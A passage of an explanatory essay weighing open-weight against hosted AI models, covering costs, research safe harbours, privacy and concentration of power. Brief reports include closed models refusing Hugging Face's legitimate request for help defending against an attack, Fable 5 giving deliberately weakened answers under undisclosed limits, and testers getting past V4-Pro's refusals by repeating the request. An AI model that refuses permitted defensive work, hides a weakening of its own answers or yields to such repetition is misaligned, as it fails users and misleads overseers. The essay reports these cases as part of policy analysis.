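The test's main weakness is that most of its numbers are unknown. The provider can count flags, but it can only guess at the value of a blocked conversation or the harm of one it missed. It also has a financial interest in the answer, because a company that sells access earns more if it keeps the weights to itself. The test counts every effect equally, even though the effects fall on different people. Fewer restrictions on an image generator benefit its users but harm the people whose photographs those users alter.

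### What users gain from having the weights

People who have a model's weights can study how it works inside, adapt it, keep it unchanged for years and run it without sending anyone their data. AISI lists all of these as benefits, and its own research on how models work sometimes requires the weights. Airbnb made a similar point to the House investigators, describing closed models as offering "limited flexibility" compared with open-weight ones.

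Closed providers can invite researchers to inspect their models, but the providers choose the researchers and the questions they may pursue. An outsider can test an open-weight model thoroughly and still not know what its developer trained it on. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

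Openly released models can be much cheaper to use. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Such savings could determine whether a school or small company uses AI at all, but they are just as useful to criminals. Hosting lets a provider make misusers pay for access, though the price is low.

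Restrictions on hosted models sometimes hurt the people they are meant to protect. When the software platform Hugging Face was attacked, it asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It used Z.ai's GLM to defend itself instead. Trusted access programmes would help only organisations that had applied before an attack, and those that do not expect one have little reason to apply.

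Open weights also protect users from losing access because of someone else's decision. When the US government's export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, a company running its own copy of another model would have been able to keep using it. However, the developer cannot fix flaws in that copy remotely, as a hosted provider can with its own model.

New versions of open models are not guaranteed. Meta, which became known for open models with Llama, kept its newer Muse Spark closed, and China is considering limits on foreign access to its leading models, according to Outlook India.

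The strongest argument for hosting a model is that releasing its weights is permanent. A provider that hosts a model can still publish the weights later if it judges the model safe. AISI's testers got past V4-Pro's few refusals by repeating the request. Hosted safeguards also fail, as Fable 5's did, but Anthropic could withdraw that model and improve its safeguards.

The benefit of delaying an open release depends on how soon a competitor will publish an equally capable model. If that will happen within three months, waiting delays the danger by three months at most. That may be long enough to help defenders who use the time to repair their software. When the harm can't be repaired, as with knowledge of how to make a toxin, waiting helps only if other developers wait too.

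### Researchers and the fear of a ban

Anyone may test an open-weight model in any way they like, but a researcher testing a hosted model for dangerous behaviour often has to ask for what the usage policy forbids, and may lose the account. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues described in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* how the terms and enforcement methods meant to stop abuse also discouraged independent safety research, because good-faith researchers feared suspension or a lawsuit. Companies' own programmes for outside researchers did not solve this, since they were small and the companies chose who took part.

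Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and report the flaws they find responsibly. Software companies had long given security researchers similar promises.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company protects such researchers from suspension. It could let independent bodies such as universities vet them in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair and open way to appeal.

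Several hundred people signed an open letter in support. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers so that it also covers research on weaknesses in models and academic work on model safety. The promise protects researchers from lawsuits but not from automatic bans.

Since then, providers have mostly expanded access through security and biology programmes that approve people in advance. A technical safe harbour would help researchers outside those fields, such as a psychologist testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The outcry in June over Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research also showed how much outsiders depend on the provider's honesty. If Anthropic had not disclosed the limits, researchers could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's real ability.

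Providers have good reason to be careful, because attackers also claim to be doing honest security work, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. If a company accepted such claims without checking them, its rules would soon stop working. Vetting by universities partly solves this problem, since an impostor would have to deceive a second organisation, but researchers without a university would still need another route.

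Open-weight models cannot fully replace hosted access for research. A hosted product combines a model with filters, hidden instructions and logs, and researchers can find out how well these work together only by testing the product itself.

### Who reads the conversations

To detect misuse, a provider has to look at what people write. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026. They allege that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent, and that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were.

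After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that OpenAI had not passed on what its reviewers read. A provider can't fully satisfy both groups, but it can tell users plainly who may read their conversations and when. If the two plaintiffs are right, OpenAI failed to do this, and it could fix that without giving up monitoring.

Defenders of hosting can also reply that providers need to look closely at only a small share of conversations, because automatic filters screen out most of them first. That share depends on the filters' false-alarm rate and on whether the provider also has people read conversations for other purposes, such as improving the model. Short storage periods also help protect privacy.

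A person who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't have to send requests to a provider, but a cloud company that rents out the model can read its customers' requests or even pass them on, as Moonshot did. The privacy benefit of open weights therefore goes mainly to people who own enough hardware, and the strongest models require the most hardware.

### Concentrated power

There is now more evidence for the concern about concentrated power raised at the 2017 workshop, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security teams get the best tools and which lawful political messages their models will write. The House chairmen want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, but even they acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash that such models offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers", as the House Homeland Security Committee reported in July.

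Kapoor and colleagues counted this among the main benefits of open models, because more people get to decide what a model may do. Many companies agree, or have an interest in agreeing. In late July the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week, according to @IT. Google and OpenAI signed a day late. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains when more people run their own.

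Defenders of hosting reply that customers can move between competing providers, though this works less well when all the large providers forbid the same thing or a government pressures them all at once. Public rules could also limit how providers use their power, as Toh and Jain propose, although the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic is a reminder that governments can abuse control over AI too.

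The defenders also point out that publishing weights is itself a use of power, because one company's decision affects people everywhere, including those who never use the model and would have objected. A hosted provider can at least reverse a bad decision if customers, courts or regulators object strongly enough.

Open weights spread control over how people use a model, but not over who can build one. Training a leading model takes money and chips that few companies have, and Chinese companies make almost all the largest and most capable open-weight models. A business that switches from Claude to Kimi to avoid depending on Anthropic keeps its copy whatever Moonshot does next, but for a better model it has to wait for Moonshot's next release and accept its licence.
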